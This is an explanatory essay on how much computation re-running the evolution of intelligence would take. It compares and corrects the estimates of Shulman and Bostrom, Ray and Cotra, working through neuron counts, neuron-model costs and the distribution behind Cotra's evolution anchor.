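# How much computation would it take to re-run the evolution of intelligence?

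## The argument that AI can be reached by re-running evolution

Human intelligence arose through undirected biological evolution, by random variation and selection. One proposed route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches humans across virtually all cognitive tasks, is to repeat that process on computers. Programmers would start with simple artificial nervous systems, copy them with variations, keep the variants that behave more intelligently, and repeat until one was as capable as a person. Natural evolution shows that this kind of search can succeed, but it happened across a whole planet over most of four billion years. Whether the approach is practical depends on how much computation a repeat would need.

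Two estimates have shaped the discussion. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom based theirs on the number of neurons in the world's animals. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, which forecasts AI from biological quantities, estimated that re-running evolution would take about 10^41 arithmetic operations. Both quantify what began as a much looser argument, only one version of which depends on an estimate of the computation.

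### Moravec and Chalmers

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the case in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), while he was still a student of John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI. He argued that intelligence has evolved more than once. Vertebrates and molluscs both include clever animals, though their common ancestor was something like a hydra, with a primitive net of nerves. He describes a filmed octopus that found a lobster in a corked fishbowl. After repeatedly probing the bowl and retreating to its lair, it wrapped three arms round the bowl and one round the cork, and pulled. Crows and ravens also evolved intelligence separately, using brain regions that mammals lack. Moravec suggested that intelligence may be easier to build than people assume.

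Moravec then compared AI to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane, and engineers far surpassed them within a few decades of the first success. Flying is very difficult without enough power for the weight, and Moravec thought AI researchers similarly lacked enough computing power. He estimated that the computers of 1976 were a million times less powerful than an intelligent nervous system, and believed that electronics could close the gap in a decade.

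*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a file stored under the initials JMC (presumably McCarthy's), disagreed within the month. It held that even a billion times the processing power might not produce human-level intelligence with the ideas of the day, but that existing computers could do it if programmed well enough. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, similarly remembers McCarthy's view that the machines were sufficient but the field still needed theoretical breakthroughs, jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins.

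In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec predicted that cheap machines powerful enough to match the human brain would be available in the 2020s. In a book chapter from the same year, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, he estimated that the information capacity of computers was growing about ten million times faster than that of nervous systems had during our evolution. These comparisons concern the computing power needed to run one brain, not the computation needed for the evolutionary search that produced it, which could be far greater.

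The philosopher David Chalmers later gave the argument a cleaner form. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, has it run roughly like this:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, then people can produce AI before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

"AI" here means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. "Before long" means within centuries, and "defeaters" are things like a disaster or a decision not to build AI. The argument for the second premise is that evolution produced intelligence without having intelligence or foresight, so people, who have both, should be able to do it much faster.

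Chalmers lists some ways to resist the argument. Evolution might have needed outside help, an enormously complex history that nobody could duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck. He therefore adds the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, which makes the second easier to accept and means that someone with these doubts must dispute the first instead. But the first premise now claims both that evolution produced intelligence, which is as well established as anything in biology, and that it did so without extraordinary luck, which nobody has observed.

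He was also cautious about how AI would arrive. He considered artificial evolution one possible path, alongside brain emulation (simulating a brain neuron by neuron), machine learning and direct programming, and remarked that every path had proved surprisingly difficult. Unlike Moravec, he thought the biggest bottleneck was software.

### Two arguments under one name

Evolution's success could give hope to engineers in two quite different ways. It might show that the problem is easier than it looks, so that clever people will find some solution of their own. Or it might supply a method that people could simply run again. Shulman and Bostrom separate these into two arguments with the same opening:

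- **1′.** Evolution produced human intelligence.
- **2′.** If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.

The evolution of intelligence is "non-hard" if a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to brains like ours, and most planets with life end up with human-level intelligence. In the opposite case, workable designs are so rare that only an extremely lucky planet finds one. The argument therefore needs a separate premise about luck, which is troublesome because every civilisation that evolved will find that evolution worked on its planet, however unlikely that was. If 2′ fails, both arguments fail.

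From there the *argument from problem difficulty* continues:

- **3′.** If the task is non-hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
- **4′.** If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

The *argument from evolutionary algorithms* replaces both steps with one:

- **3″.** Computers will before long be fast enough to match, on a human timescale, the cumulative optimisation power of the natural selection that led to us.

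Its conclusion is that engineers who run such algorithms will get some of the results that evolution got, human-level intelligence among them.

Premise 3′ is a claim about engineers and contains no quantity. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the evidence for it has to come from outside the evolutionary argument, from some record of people solving problems of this kind. They add that someone confident enough in AI researchers would expect them to solve even problems that are extremely difficult for evolution, and so would not need the evolutionary argument. The argument assumes that the finished program will run on feasible hardware, but it makes no assumption about how much computation a blind search for that program would take.

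Premise 3″ is a different sort of claim because it compares the computation needed to repeat evolution with the computation people will be able to afford. It is true only if the second amount catches up with the first, which nobody can judge by intuition. Shulman and Bostrom tried to work it out, found straightforward simulation far out of reach, and could not say how much computation a cleverer search would save. A reader who gives up 3″ can still appeal to problem difficulty, but would then have to defend 3′.

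### What an evolutionary algorithm does

An evolutionary algorithm is a program that varies candidate solutions, scores them with a rule called the fitness function, keeps the better ones and repeats. An older name for one kind is "genetic algorithm".

A simple program can evolve strings of six binary digits, scoring each string by the number of 1s in it. It starts with four random strings. In each round it keeps the two highest-scoring strings, makes one copy of each, and flips one randomly chosen digit in each copy.

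| Round | Population, with scores | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101101 (4), 110100 (3), 010010 (2), 000100 (1) | 101101, 110100 |
| 1 | 101101 (4), 110100 (3), and the new 111101 (5), 110000 (2) | 111101, 101101 |
| 2 | 111101 (5), 101101 (4), and the new 111111 (6), 001101 (3) | 111111, the best possible |

The mutations in this run were lucky, and most runs would take longer. Still, the program reached the best string after testing eight of the 64 possible candidates, without a description of that string.

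The bill is easy to work out. Each test means looking at six digits, say six operations, and there were eight tests, so 48 operations. In general:

**total cost = number of candidates tested × cost of testing one**

Copying and flipping add a little computation, but the addition is negligible when the test is demanding. Shulman and Bostrom note that evaluating the fitness function typically takes the most computation, and that for artificial intelligence it would take a great deal. A program can't measure a candidate brain's intelligence by counting its 1s. It plausibly has to grow the brain, let it learn and observe it thinking. If one such test took a trillion operations, the same eight tests would take eight trillion, while the mutations would take as many operations as before.

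Natural selection works through survival and reproduction, without an explicit fitness function to score each organism. Channon (1996), in *The Evolutionary Emergence route to Artificial Intelligence*, argued that programmers should not use one either, because nobody can specify what intelligence is. Even without a fitness function, the computer would still have to simulate the creatures' lives in some world.

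The other factor, the number of candidates, depends on whether partial success raises the score. In the example, 111101 scores higher than 101101, so selection can favor strings that are closer to 111111. If 111111 scored one and every other string scored zero, selection could not favor one wrong string over another, and the program could only try strings until it hit the right one. There are only 64 strings of six digits, but about 10^30 strings of 100 digits.

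Moravec explained in 1976 why building in stages makes a search easier. The effort rises exponentially with the size of what must be found at once, but only linearly with the number of stages. If a design of 100 binary digits splits into ten parts of ten digits, and each part can be tested separately, the search needs at most 10 × 2^10, or 10,240, trials, plus some effort for planning. Moravec thought evolution had worked this way, from amino acids to proteins to cells to organs.

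In *What is Thought?* (2004), quoted in Palermo (2020), *Book Review*, the physicist Eric Baum very roughly estimated that evolution ran through 10^35 creatures on the way to humans (Shulman and Bostrom give his range as 10^30 to 10^40). He took the program in human DNA to be about 80 million bits long. With one trial per creature, evolution could have tried every string only up to a length of a little over 100 bits, so it cannot have been searching by brute force. A method whose effort grew only as the fourth power of the length would need about 10^32 trials for 80 million bits, which is within Baum's estimate. Palermo says the comparison is loose, because it is unclear what "the fittest organism" would mean and genes are not obviously like a program that prints out fixed data. But the comparison makes a good case that evolution could proceed by gradual improvement, though it doesn't show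 how much luck that took.

### Units and targets

The total computation needed to re-run evolution is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. A machine's speed is measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A machine that runs at 10^18 FLOP/s for a year (about 3 × 10^7 seconds) performs about 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

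People often confuse a rate of computation with a total amount. Shulman and Bostrom give their result as a rate, the speed a computer would need to finish within a year, while Cotra gives hers as a total. To compare the results, one must first multiply the rate by 3 × 10^7, roughly the number of seconds in a year.

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so six orders of magnitude are a factor of a million. Multiplying powers of ten means adding their exponents, so 10^20 candidates at 10^15 FLOP each require 10^35 FLOP in total. These quantities are so uncertain that an error of a factor of two hardly matters.

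The two estimates also have different targets. Shulman and Bostrom mean systems that match or exceed human performance in virtually all domains, which is AGI in the sense used here. They doubt that any such system would be uniformly human-level, since software already outperforms people in many fields. "Human-level" is ambiguous in other ways too. A post for an online *Superintelligence Reading Group* pointed out that if the term meant able to replace most people in their jobs, farm machinery might already qualify, because almost everyone used to work in farming.

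Cotra's target is transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. This differs from AGI, which is defined by what a system can do. The two would probably arrive close together, but they might not. A collection of narrower systems that automated most scientific research might transform the economy without matching people at everything, and an AGI that cost far more to run than a human salary might change little at first.

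### Where the count begins

Life is several times older than brains, and a full re-run of evolution would have to start with the first cells. Estimates usually start with the first nervous systems instead. Shulman and Bostrom explain that only a small part of all the selection on Earth went into intelligence, and an engineer can skip much of the rest. For example, computers run on electricity, so nobody has to reinvent the molecules that supply a cell with energy, even though molecular evolution may have taken up a large share of all past selection.

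If the key insights for AI lie in the structure of nervous systems, then the relevant evolutionary history is less than a billion years long. Shulman and Bostrom credit this reasoning to the AI researcher Shane Legg, who used it in 2008 to argue that people could repeat evolution's progress in much less time and with much less computation, though he granted that evolution's full resources are far out of reach. Leaving out the first three billion years shortens the history by a factor of about four. Leaving out single-celled organisms reduces the computation much more, because they outnumber the world's insects by about eleven orders of magnitude.

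Baum objects that some of the useful work came earlier. He argues that evolution gradually got better at evolving because the organisation of the genome improved. His main example is the set of "toolkit" genes that control how a body develops. One of them, *ey*, in effect means "build an eye here". Once such genes exist, a small mutation can lengthen the legs or enlarge the brain, where before it would mostly have produced a meaningless change. In the worked example, this would be like the program swapping whole blocks that already do something instead of flipping single digits. Baum also points to sex, which he says speeds up the search and lets a population survive much higher mutation rates. More tentatively, he suggests that non-coding stretches are placed inside genes so that recombination exchanges sensible units. Palermo quotes him as saying that evolution worked for billions of years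 before it had structures like these.

The dispute is about what an engineer can design by hand. Legg's starting point assumes the engineer already has a good way of encoding brains, one in which small changes tend to be meaningful. If people can design such an encoding, the count of computation can fairly begin with the first neurons and leave out the billions of years of microbial evolution before them. If they would have to find it by search too, a count that begins there is too low, and nobody has estimated by how much.

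## Shulman and Bostrom's count of neurons

Shulman and Bostrom count neurons rather than whole animals, because the computation needed to test a creature's brain depends mostly on how many neurons it has and how long they run. Testing a honeybee's brain, for example, takes far more computation than testing a worm's. Their estimate multiplies three numbers: the number of neurons alive in the world at any moment, the computation per second needed to simulate one, and the length of the history since the first nervous systems.

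### From insects to 10^25 neurons

They begin with insects, which dominate animal life on land. Ants alone make up some 15–20% of the mass of land animals. For the number of insects they use a 1952 estimate of 10^19. Brain size varies a lot between species. A honeybee has just under a million neurons, an ant about 250,000 and a fruit fly about 100,000, while most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. Shulman and Bostrom give every insect a fruit fly's brain, which they intend as a generous assumption:

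**10^19 insects × 10^5 neurons each = 10^24 neurons**

Shulman and Bostrom then multiply by ten to allow for birds, reptiles, mammals, copepods (tiny crustaceans) and other animals, which gives 10^25 neurons.

Almost all of the estimated computation goes to simulating very small animals, and humans add little to the total. Before farming there were fewer than 10^7 humans, with under 10^11 neurons each, so all human brains together held fewer than 10^18 neurons, less than a ten-millionth of the total count. Shulman and Bostrom mention that humans have unusually many synapses (connections) per neuron, which could mean that a human neuron takes more computation to simulate. But even if it took a million times as much as an insect neuron, including humans would increase the total computation by at most a tenth.

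### The cost of simulating one neuron

The second number depends on how much detail a simulation needs, and its possible values span a much wider range than the first's. Shulman and Bostrom take their figures from a 2008 roadmap for brain emulation that Bostrom wrote with Anders Sandberg.

Extremely simple models need about 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or one operation per simulated millisecond. A typical one adds up the neuron's incoming signals, lets the sum decay over time, and fires when the sum reaches a threshold.

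The Hodgkin–Huxley model needs 1.2 million FLOP/s. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published it in 1952, after measuring electric currents in the giant nerve fibre of the squid. It represents the cell's membrane as an electrical circuit, in which the membrane stores charge and charged atoms cross it by three routes: sodium channels, potassium channels and a small leak. The main equation tracks the voltage V across the membrane:

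**C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L)**

C is the membrane's capacity to store charge and I is the current coming in. Each g is the maximum conductance of one route, and each E is the voltage at which the current through that route stops. The variables m, h and n run from 0 to 1 and describe how far the channels are open. Each has its own equation, which depends on V. Feedback between the voltage and the channels produces a nerve impulse. A rise in voltage opens the sodium channels, and sodium rushes in and raises the voltage further. Then the sodium channels shut and potassium flows out, lowering the voltage again. The computer must update all four variables (V, m, h and n) in very small time steps, so the model takes about 1,200 operations per simulated millisecond.

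In its basic form, this model gives the whole cell a single voltage, but real neurons have long branches, and the voltage differs from one part to another. A multicompartmental model divides the neuron into many short segments, each with its own equations, and links them together. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that this raises the computation by another three to four orders of magnitude, to roughly 10^9 to 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron.

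A programmer could use less computation by modelling the behaviour of whole groups of neurons instead of single neurons. Shulman and Bostrom think this might reduce the computation by two to three orders of magnitude compared with the simple models, to between 1 and 10 FLOP/s per neuron.

In an earlier paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom had discussed a problem with this lower-computation option. He considered replacing modules of a thousand neurons in a simulated human brain with something that needs less computation. But he pointed out that unless people could build such modules without first building a whole brain, they could use this shortcut only after they already had human-equivalent AI. The problem looks worse for evolution than for copying one finished brain, because a programmer has to know what a group of neurons does to replace it with a summary, and mutations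 in an evolving population keep changing what the groups do.

### A billion years in one year

Shulman and Bostrom ask how fast a computer would have to be to finish the job in a year. They take a billion years of evolution, which they note is longer than nervous systems have existed. The simulation must then run a billion times faster than life:

**speed needed = 10^25 neurons × 10^9 × cost per neuron = 10^34 × cost per neuron**

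The total computation is this speed multiplied by the 3 × 10^7 seconds in a year.

| Neuron model | Cost per neuron (FLOP/s) | Speed needed (FLOP/s) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract, for groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Simple | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1.2 × 10^6 | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Multicompartmental | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

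These inputs give a range of 10^34 to 10^44 FLOP/s, while Shulman and Bostrom print 10^31 to 10^44. The top of their range is right, but the bottom appears to be a thousand times too low. To reach 10^31 with 10^25 neurons, each neuron would have to use a thousandth of a FLOP/s, or one operation every 17 minutes. They may have taken off the three orders of magnitude for abstract models twice, which would produce the printed figure, but this is only a guess.

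The range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s does not look like an isolated typo. It appears twice in the copy of Shulman and Bostrom's paper on Bostrom's website, which carries the page reference from the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, where the paper was published. Bostrom then reused the passage in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A reader's blog post, *Highlighted passages from Bostrom's Superintelligence* (2016), transcribes it with the same number of neurons, costs per neuron, billion years and final range. The only new number is the speed of the supercomputer Bostrom uses for comparison.

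Later in the book, according to the same transcription, Bostrom reuses the range 10^31 to 10^44, which was earlier a speed, as the total number of operations needed to simulate all the neural activity in the history of life. His inputs imply a total of 3 × 10^41 to 4 × 10^51 FLOP, so the bottom of the range is too low by a factor of about 30 billion. His argument at that point still holds, because he uses the range only to show how large 10^85 operations would be.

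The error matters more when comparing estimates. Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP is within a factor of three of the corrected low end, but more than 300 times the total implied by the printed low end. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) sets out the inputs behind Cotra's figure.

### Checking the number of neurons

The figure of 10^25 neurons rests on an old count of insects, one species' neuron count applied to all of them, and a rounded-up allowance for other animals. In *How many neurons are there?*, commissioned by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, Ray (2017) redid the count group by group. For each group of very numerous animals, Ray looked for a species whose neurons had been counted and multiplied that number by the group's population.

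| Neurons alive today | Shulman and Bostrom | Ray |
|---|---|---|
| Insects and other small land arthropods | 10^24 | 1 to 2 × 10^23 |
| Nematodes (roundworms) | no separate figure | 1 to 8 × 10^23 |
| Fish | no separate figure | 0.4 to 1.4 × 10^23 |
| Copepods, birds, reptiles and mammals | no separate figure | under 10^22 |
| All animals | 10^25 | 3 × 10^23 to 10^24 |

Ray's total is 10 to 30 times smaller, with a stated uncertainty of about an order of magnitude. These figures come from the report's summary, but the body of the version on Eukaryote Writes Blog gives a different total for all animals, 1 to 3 × 10^24.

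Most of the difference in the first row comes from which animals were counted as insects. Ray found that a literature estimate of 10^19 "insects", the number Shulman and Bostrom also use, included mites, which are arachnids, and springtails, small soil animals that zoologists no longer class as insects. These two groups made up at least two-thirds of the animals in most of the reports from English fields, and more than 95% in two other studies. Ray therefore assumed that only 1–5% of the 10^19 had as many brain neurons as a fruit fly, and treated the rest as springtails, with about 5,800 neurons each. Nobody has formally counted a springtail's neurons, so that figure comes from scaling down the fruit fly's count by body size.

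Shulman and Bostrom's figure of 10^19 may be high. Reducing Suffering's *How many wild animals are there* gives a range of 10^17 to 10^19 for land arthropods, which puts their figure at the upper end.

Shulman and Bostrom's extra factor of ten for other animals is easier to defend than the examples they give for it. Copepods are extremely numerous, but Ray estimates that an adult has only about 700 neurons, and birds and mammals have large brains but small populations. Together, these groups add at most a few per cent. Nematodes and fish, which they don't mention, add much more. The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons, but soil and seabed contain hundreds of billions of billions of such worms. On Ray's figures, including the other animals multiplies the total for land arthropods by between two and ten.

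Shulman and Bostrom also assume that as many neurons were alive throughout the past billion years as are alive today. That can't be right, since Ray puts the evolution of insects at only 470 million years ago. Ray therefore counts in neuron-years (one neuron living for one year). Shulman and Bostrom's figures amount to 10^34 neuron-years. Ray first assumed that the number of neurons rose and fell with the mass of carbon in multicellular life, which gave a maximum of about 7 × 10^32, roughly 15 times lower. Ray also made an estimate that assumed insects had stayed at their present density for 470 million years, which gave about 10^32, roughly 90 times lower than Shulman and Bostrom's figure.

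Cutting a billion years to 470 million only halves the total, so most of the gap comes from the smaller number of neurons alive at once. Using Ray's neuron-years would lower the range of speeds from 10^34–10^44 to about 10^32–10^43 FLOP/s. By coincidence, the new low end is near the figure that Shulman and Bostrom printed by mistake.

A better census of soil animals would therefore change the estimate by one or two orders of magnitude, far less than the ten orders of magnitude that depend on the choice of neuron model.

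### Whole lives and every branch

The estimate includes every neuron in every animal for its whole life. Shulman and Bostrom think it plausible that a good test of competence would need far fewer operations. If a creature lives for a month and the program can score it after an hour, this cuts the computation by a factor of about 700. The reduction depends on the ability being tested. A reflex can be tested in seconds, but a test of learning must last long enough for the creature to learn something.

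The count also includes every branch of the animal family tree. According to Shulman and Bostrom, the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. This tiny wormlike creature was also an ancestor of nematodes. So the nematodes and insects that dominate the count have been evolving separately from our ancestors for more than half a billion years. In that time their brains can have influenced ours only indirectly, for example because our ancestors ate those animals or caught parasites from them.

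Leaving these branches out would save a lot of computation. Ray estimates that all the vertebrates that ever lived total between 1.5 × 10^31 and 5.3 × 10^31 neuron-years, which is 200 to 700 times less than Shulman and Bostrom's total for all animals. However, an engineer would need hindsight to know which branches to leave out. Someone watching a fresh run would see a population of small worms and couldn't tell which would have clever descendants. Our own history might also mislead, because following it would mean cutting the branch that led to the octopus. Copying the broad outline of vertebrate history is reasonable to try, but natural selection worked without that information.

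Both assumptions raise the estimate, perhaps unnecessarily. But it leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings, and it assumes that one planet's worth of evolution is enough. The range is best understood as a rough measure of how much neural activity there has been on Earth. A successful search could need much more computation or much less.

### The comparison with computers in 2012

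When Shulman and Bostrom wrote, the fastest supercomputer was Japan's K computer, at 10^16 FLOP/s. Ordinary computers had recently been taking about 6.7 years to become ten times more powerful, which is a doubling every two years, the pace usually known as Moore's law. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that even another century of growth at that pace would not close the gap.

With their printed range, this is only just true. At that pace, computing power grows by about 15 orders of magnitude in a century, and 10^31 is exactly 15 orders above the K computer, so the wait would be 100 years and a few months. With the corrected low end, the gap is 18 orders and the wait is about 120 years. For the most detailed neuron models, the gap is 28 orders and the wait is nearly 190 years. The arithmetic mistake made their conclusion look weaker than it was. By the time *Superintelligence* was published, the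 fastest supercomputer was China's Tianhe-2, at 3.39 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which shortens these waits by less than four years.

Shulman and Bostrom expected more machines or a longer run to add only a few orders of magnitude. In a comment on *Superintelligence reading group 3*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, Christiano suggested $500 billion as a conservative value for a successful re-run of evolution. That would buy something like 10,000 very large supercomputers for a year, or about 10^20 FLOP/s. He took Bostrom's range to be 10^30 to 10^40, which is 10 to 20 orders of magnitude more, and expected 35 years of hardware progress to reduce the gap to between 5 and 15.

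If the range starts at 10^34, Christiano's gap starts at 14 orders of magnitude instead of 10. At 6.7 years per order of magnitude, a buyer with $500 billion could have expected to close the gap in about 94 years with the most abstract neuron models, or about 114 years with simple models of single neurons, provided that Moore's law lasted.

Premise 3″ holds that computers will soon be fast enough to match natural selection. Shulman and Bostrom judge that a straightforward simulation with historical numbers of neurons is "severely out of reach", even if Moore's law continues for a century. They do not reject the premise, however, because an engineer could avoid many of natural selection's inefficiencies, such as selecting for defences against parasites. They say that, for all anyone knows, this could save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

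A reduction of 5 orders of magnitude would still leave a gap of at least 13 between the K computer and the least demanding simulation, or almost 90 years of Moore's law. A reduction of 10 would leave 8, or a little over 50 years. With a reduction of 25, the K computer could have run the least demanding simulation in 2012, and a computer able to run the most detailed one would have been about 20 years away. Shulman and Bostrom write that the argument might need clever search to cut the computation by as many as thirty orders of magnitude, and that working out the real figure was beyond the scope of their paper, so they fall back on the argument from problem difficulty.

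## Cotra's evolution anchor of 10^41 operations

Cotra (2020) made a similar estimate in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, but her aim was to forecast when an AI project might be able to afford the computation needed to train a transformative model ("TAI" is transformative AI). She estimated that computation under six hypotheses, each of which starts from a biological quantity. One starts from what a single human brain computes between birth and age 32, one from everything that animal brains have computed since the first neurons, and four from the speed of the human brain combined with trends in machine learning. Three of these four differ in how long a model must act before anyone can tell whether a change improved it. Under the fourth, the genome hypothesis, the model has only as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the human genome has bytes.

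The central estimates run from about 10^28 FLOP for the lifetime hypothesis to 10^41 for the evolution hypothesis, which Cotra calls the evolution anchor. All six estimates are for the methods of 2020, and she expects the requirement to fall as algorithms improve. The report was a draft for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, but it became influential. Ahuja and Schmidt cite a survey about when transformative AI might arrive, in which people named the report more often than any source except their own reasoning.

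The evolution anchor is the most pessimistic of the six. It assumes that researchers' methods are about as efficient as natural selection, so human design saves almost no computation compared with starting selection from a randomly connected net of a few dozen nerve cells. It also assumes that a transformative model needs some ability that evolution optimised for, such as learning a new skill from few examples. Cotra gives it only 10% weight and uses it mainly as a rough upper bound. *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* later used evolution's computation as an upper bound too.

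### Worms and seconds

The estimate multiplies the time since the first neurons by the computation that all brains perform in a second.

To estimate how long nervous systems have been evolving, Cotra reasons that virtually all animals have neurons of some form, so the first nervous systems probably appeared around when animals split from the other eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus). According to timetree.org, an online database of such splits, this was about 600 million years ago, which she rounds to 10^16 seconds.

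For the rate, she uses nematodes, the tiny roundworms that outnumber all other animals. She puts their population at 10^21, the middle of the range of 10^20 to 10^22 given by Reducing Suffering, which describes its figures as the author's amateur estimates. The best-studied nematode, *C. elegans*, has about 7,500 synapses, and she assumes 10^4 FLOP/s per worm, or a little over one operation per synapse per second.

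**10^21 worms × 10^4 FLOP/s each = 10^25 FLOP/s**

**10^25 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP**

In *Global soil nematode abundance under current and future climate scenarios*, Van den Hoogen, Geisen and Crowther report 4.4 × 10^20 nematodes in the world's surface soils, based on their 2019 mapping. That figure excludes deeper soil and the seabed, so the estimate of 10^21 worms for the whole planet is reasonable.

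Cotra multiplies by 10^16 seconds, or about 320 million years, which is shorter than either of the periods she cites. She first gives an age of 600 million years, which is 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, and a few lines later refers to "~1 billion years of evolutionary history", which would be 3.2 × 10^16 seconds. Ahuja and Schmidt repeat the mismatch when they equate 10^9 years with 10^16 seconds. With 600 million years the product is 2 × 10^41 FLOP, and with a billion it is 3 × 10^41.

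Another inconsistency comes later in the report, where Cotra has our ancestors performing 3 × 10^24 FLOP/s instead of 10^25. She is comparing evolution with AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II and took about 10^23 FLOP to train. The comparison is meant to show how little computation machine learning had used so far, and on either figure the whole training run equals less than one second of evolution. Both slips look like leftovers from earlier drafts, though that is a guess, and neither matters much in an estimate this rough.

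### The check against humans

Cotra then compares the worms with people. She puts the human brain at about 10^15 FLOP/s, so seven billion people perform

**7 × 10^9 × 10^15 = 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s**

which is nearly as much as all the nematodes together. She takes this to mean that the animals with the smallest brains and the animals with the largest now contribute comparable amounts. But the human population is far larger today than it was for most of our history, while the population of tiny animals has probably stayed similar. She concludes that the average ancestor was tiny, and lets the nematode stand for all of them. The ten million people who might have been alive before farming would have performed 10^22 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the worms' total.

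This is a sound reason to ignore humans, but not to ignore the animals in between. *Total number of neurons and welfare of animal populations* (Grilo, 2025) presents a census of neurons to compare the welfare of different animals, and it includes some of the groups that Cotra leaves out.

| Animals alive today | Neurons, from Grilo | Cost per neuron at which the group reaches 10^25 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
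| Soil nematodes | 1.2 × 10^23 | 85 FLOP/s |
| Soil ants, termites, springtails and mites | 6 × 10^22 | 170 FLOP/s |
| Wild fish | 10^22 | 1,000 FLOP/s |
| Humans | 7 × 10^20 | 14,000 FLOP/s |

Some of these counts are weakly supported. Grilo used a language model's guesses for the number of neurons in a typical mite, springtail or soil nematode. Ray's range for fish, described earlier, is 4 to 14 times higher than Grilo's.

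The last column can be compared with Cotra's own figures. A worm with 302 neurons and 10^4 FLOP/s uses 33 FLOP/s per neuron. A human brain with 86 billion neurons and 10^15 FLOP/s uses about 12,000 per neuron, because human neurons have far more synapses. Given these figures, the conditions for other animals to do more computing than all of Cotra's nematodes are easy to meet. Soil arthropods alone do so if an insect neuron uses just over five times as many FLOP/s as a worm neuron, and fish alone do so if a fish neuron uses a twelfth as many as a human one.

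Suppose both groups perform 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron. Together they would perform about 7 × 10^25 FLOP/s, or roughly 10^42 FLOP over the 470 million years that insects have existed. So a fuller count by Cotra's method would probably be about ten times higher than hers.

Assuming that tiny animals were always about as numerous as they are now tends instead to make the estimate too high. Soil nematodes need soil, and there was little of it before plants spread over the land, less than 500 million years ago. Their numbers also depend on climate. Van den Hoogen and colleagues find 38% of them in sub-Arctic regions and only 21% in the tropics, so a planet without cold northern soils may have had fewer worms. But their numbers would have to change very greatly to affect the estimate as much as the computation assumed for each neuron does.

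### From one number to a distribution

Nobody could be confident that the answer is 10^41 and not 10^39. Cotra therefore turns the figure into a probability distribution, in two steps.

Cotra begins with the uncertainty in each input: the length of the period, the computation in a nematode's nervous system and the average population size. She then adds her uncertainty about how artificial neural networks compare with brains, since a network might need more or less computation than a brain to do the same work.

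She then multiplies the result by a second uncertain factor for how much better or worse than evolution researchers might do. The logarithm of this factor follows a bell curve skewed to the left, with a longer tail towards smaller amounts of computation. The median is zero orders of magnitude, so researchers are as likely to need more computation than evolution used as they are to need less. The standard deviation is about five orders of magnitude.

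The calculation is like a long series of random draws. In one draw, the inputs might give 10^42 FLOP and the factor might be 10^−6. Multiplying them gives a requirement of 10^36 FLOP. In another, the inputs might give 10^40 FLOP and the factor might be 10^2, for a requirement of 10^42 FLOP. The results form the distribution, and Cotra reports a median of about 10^41 FLOP.

The distribution is very wide. If it were a symmetrical bell curve of the same width, a sixth of the probability would lie below 10^36 FLOP and another sixth above 10^46. Because it is skewed, its lower tail is longer than that curve's and its upper tail is shorter.

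Almost all of this width comes from the second factor. Independent uncertainties combine by squares, so if the biological inputs were together uncertain by two orders of magnitude, the total spread would be √(5² + 2²), or about 5.4 orders. Removing the biological uncertainty entirely would only reduce the spread to 5. Cotra uses the same five orders of magnitude for the lifetime hypothesis, where she says she chose them based on her beliefs about algorithmic progress. The width of the evolution anchor therefore mostly reflects a judgement about algorithmic progress.

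Cotra also adjusts the low end of the distribution, arguing that if 10^23 FLOP were enough, some company would already have trained a transformative model, because AlphaStar had used that much. She sets the probability that less would be enough to roughly zero and discounts the probabilities of amounts between 10^23 and 10^27, with smaller discounts for larger amounts. This removes about 30% of the lifetime hypothesis's probability but less than 5% of the evolution anchor's.

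The distribution covers only the total amount of computation and leaves the size of the model open. Cotra mentions a few ways of using that much computation. A project could train a model that performs 10^18 FLOP for each second of experience, about a thousand times as much as a brain, on an amount of data in line with existing trends. It could also train a smaller model on far more data, or let the model grow during training, as animal brains did during evolution.

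### Why the centre stayed at 10^41

Cotra left the centre of the evolution anchor at its biological starting point, although she believes there are fairly straightforward ways to improve on natural selection, such as smaller populations and less noisy tests of fitness. Those improvements could have justified a lower centre. She did make an adjustment of this kind, upwards, for the lifetime hypothesis. A human brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in 32 years, and she centred that distribution a thousand times higher, partly because existing models need much more experience than people do.

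Part of her explanation is that she wanted to keep the report simple and had spent the least time thinking about this hypothesis. She also had not investigated the inputs very thoroughly, and expected that more research could easily improve them.

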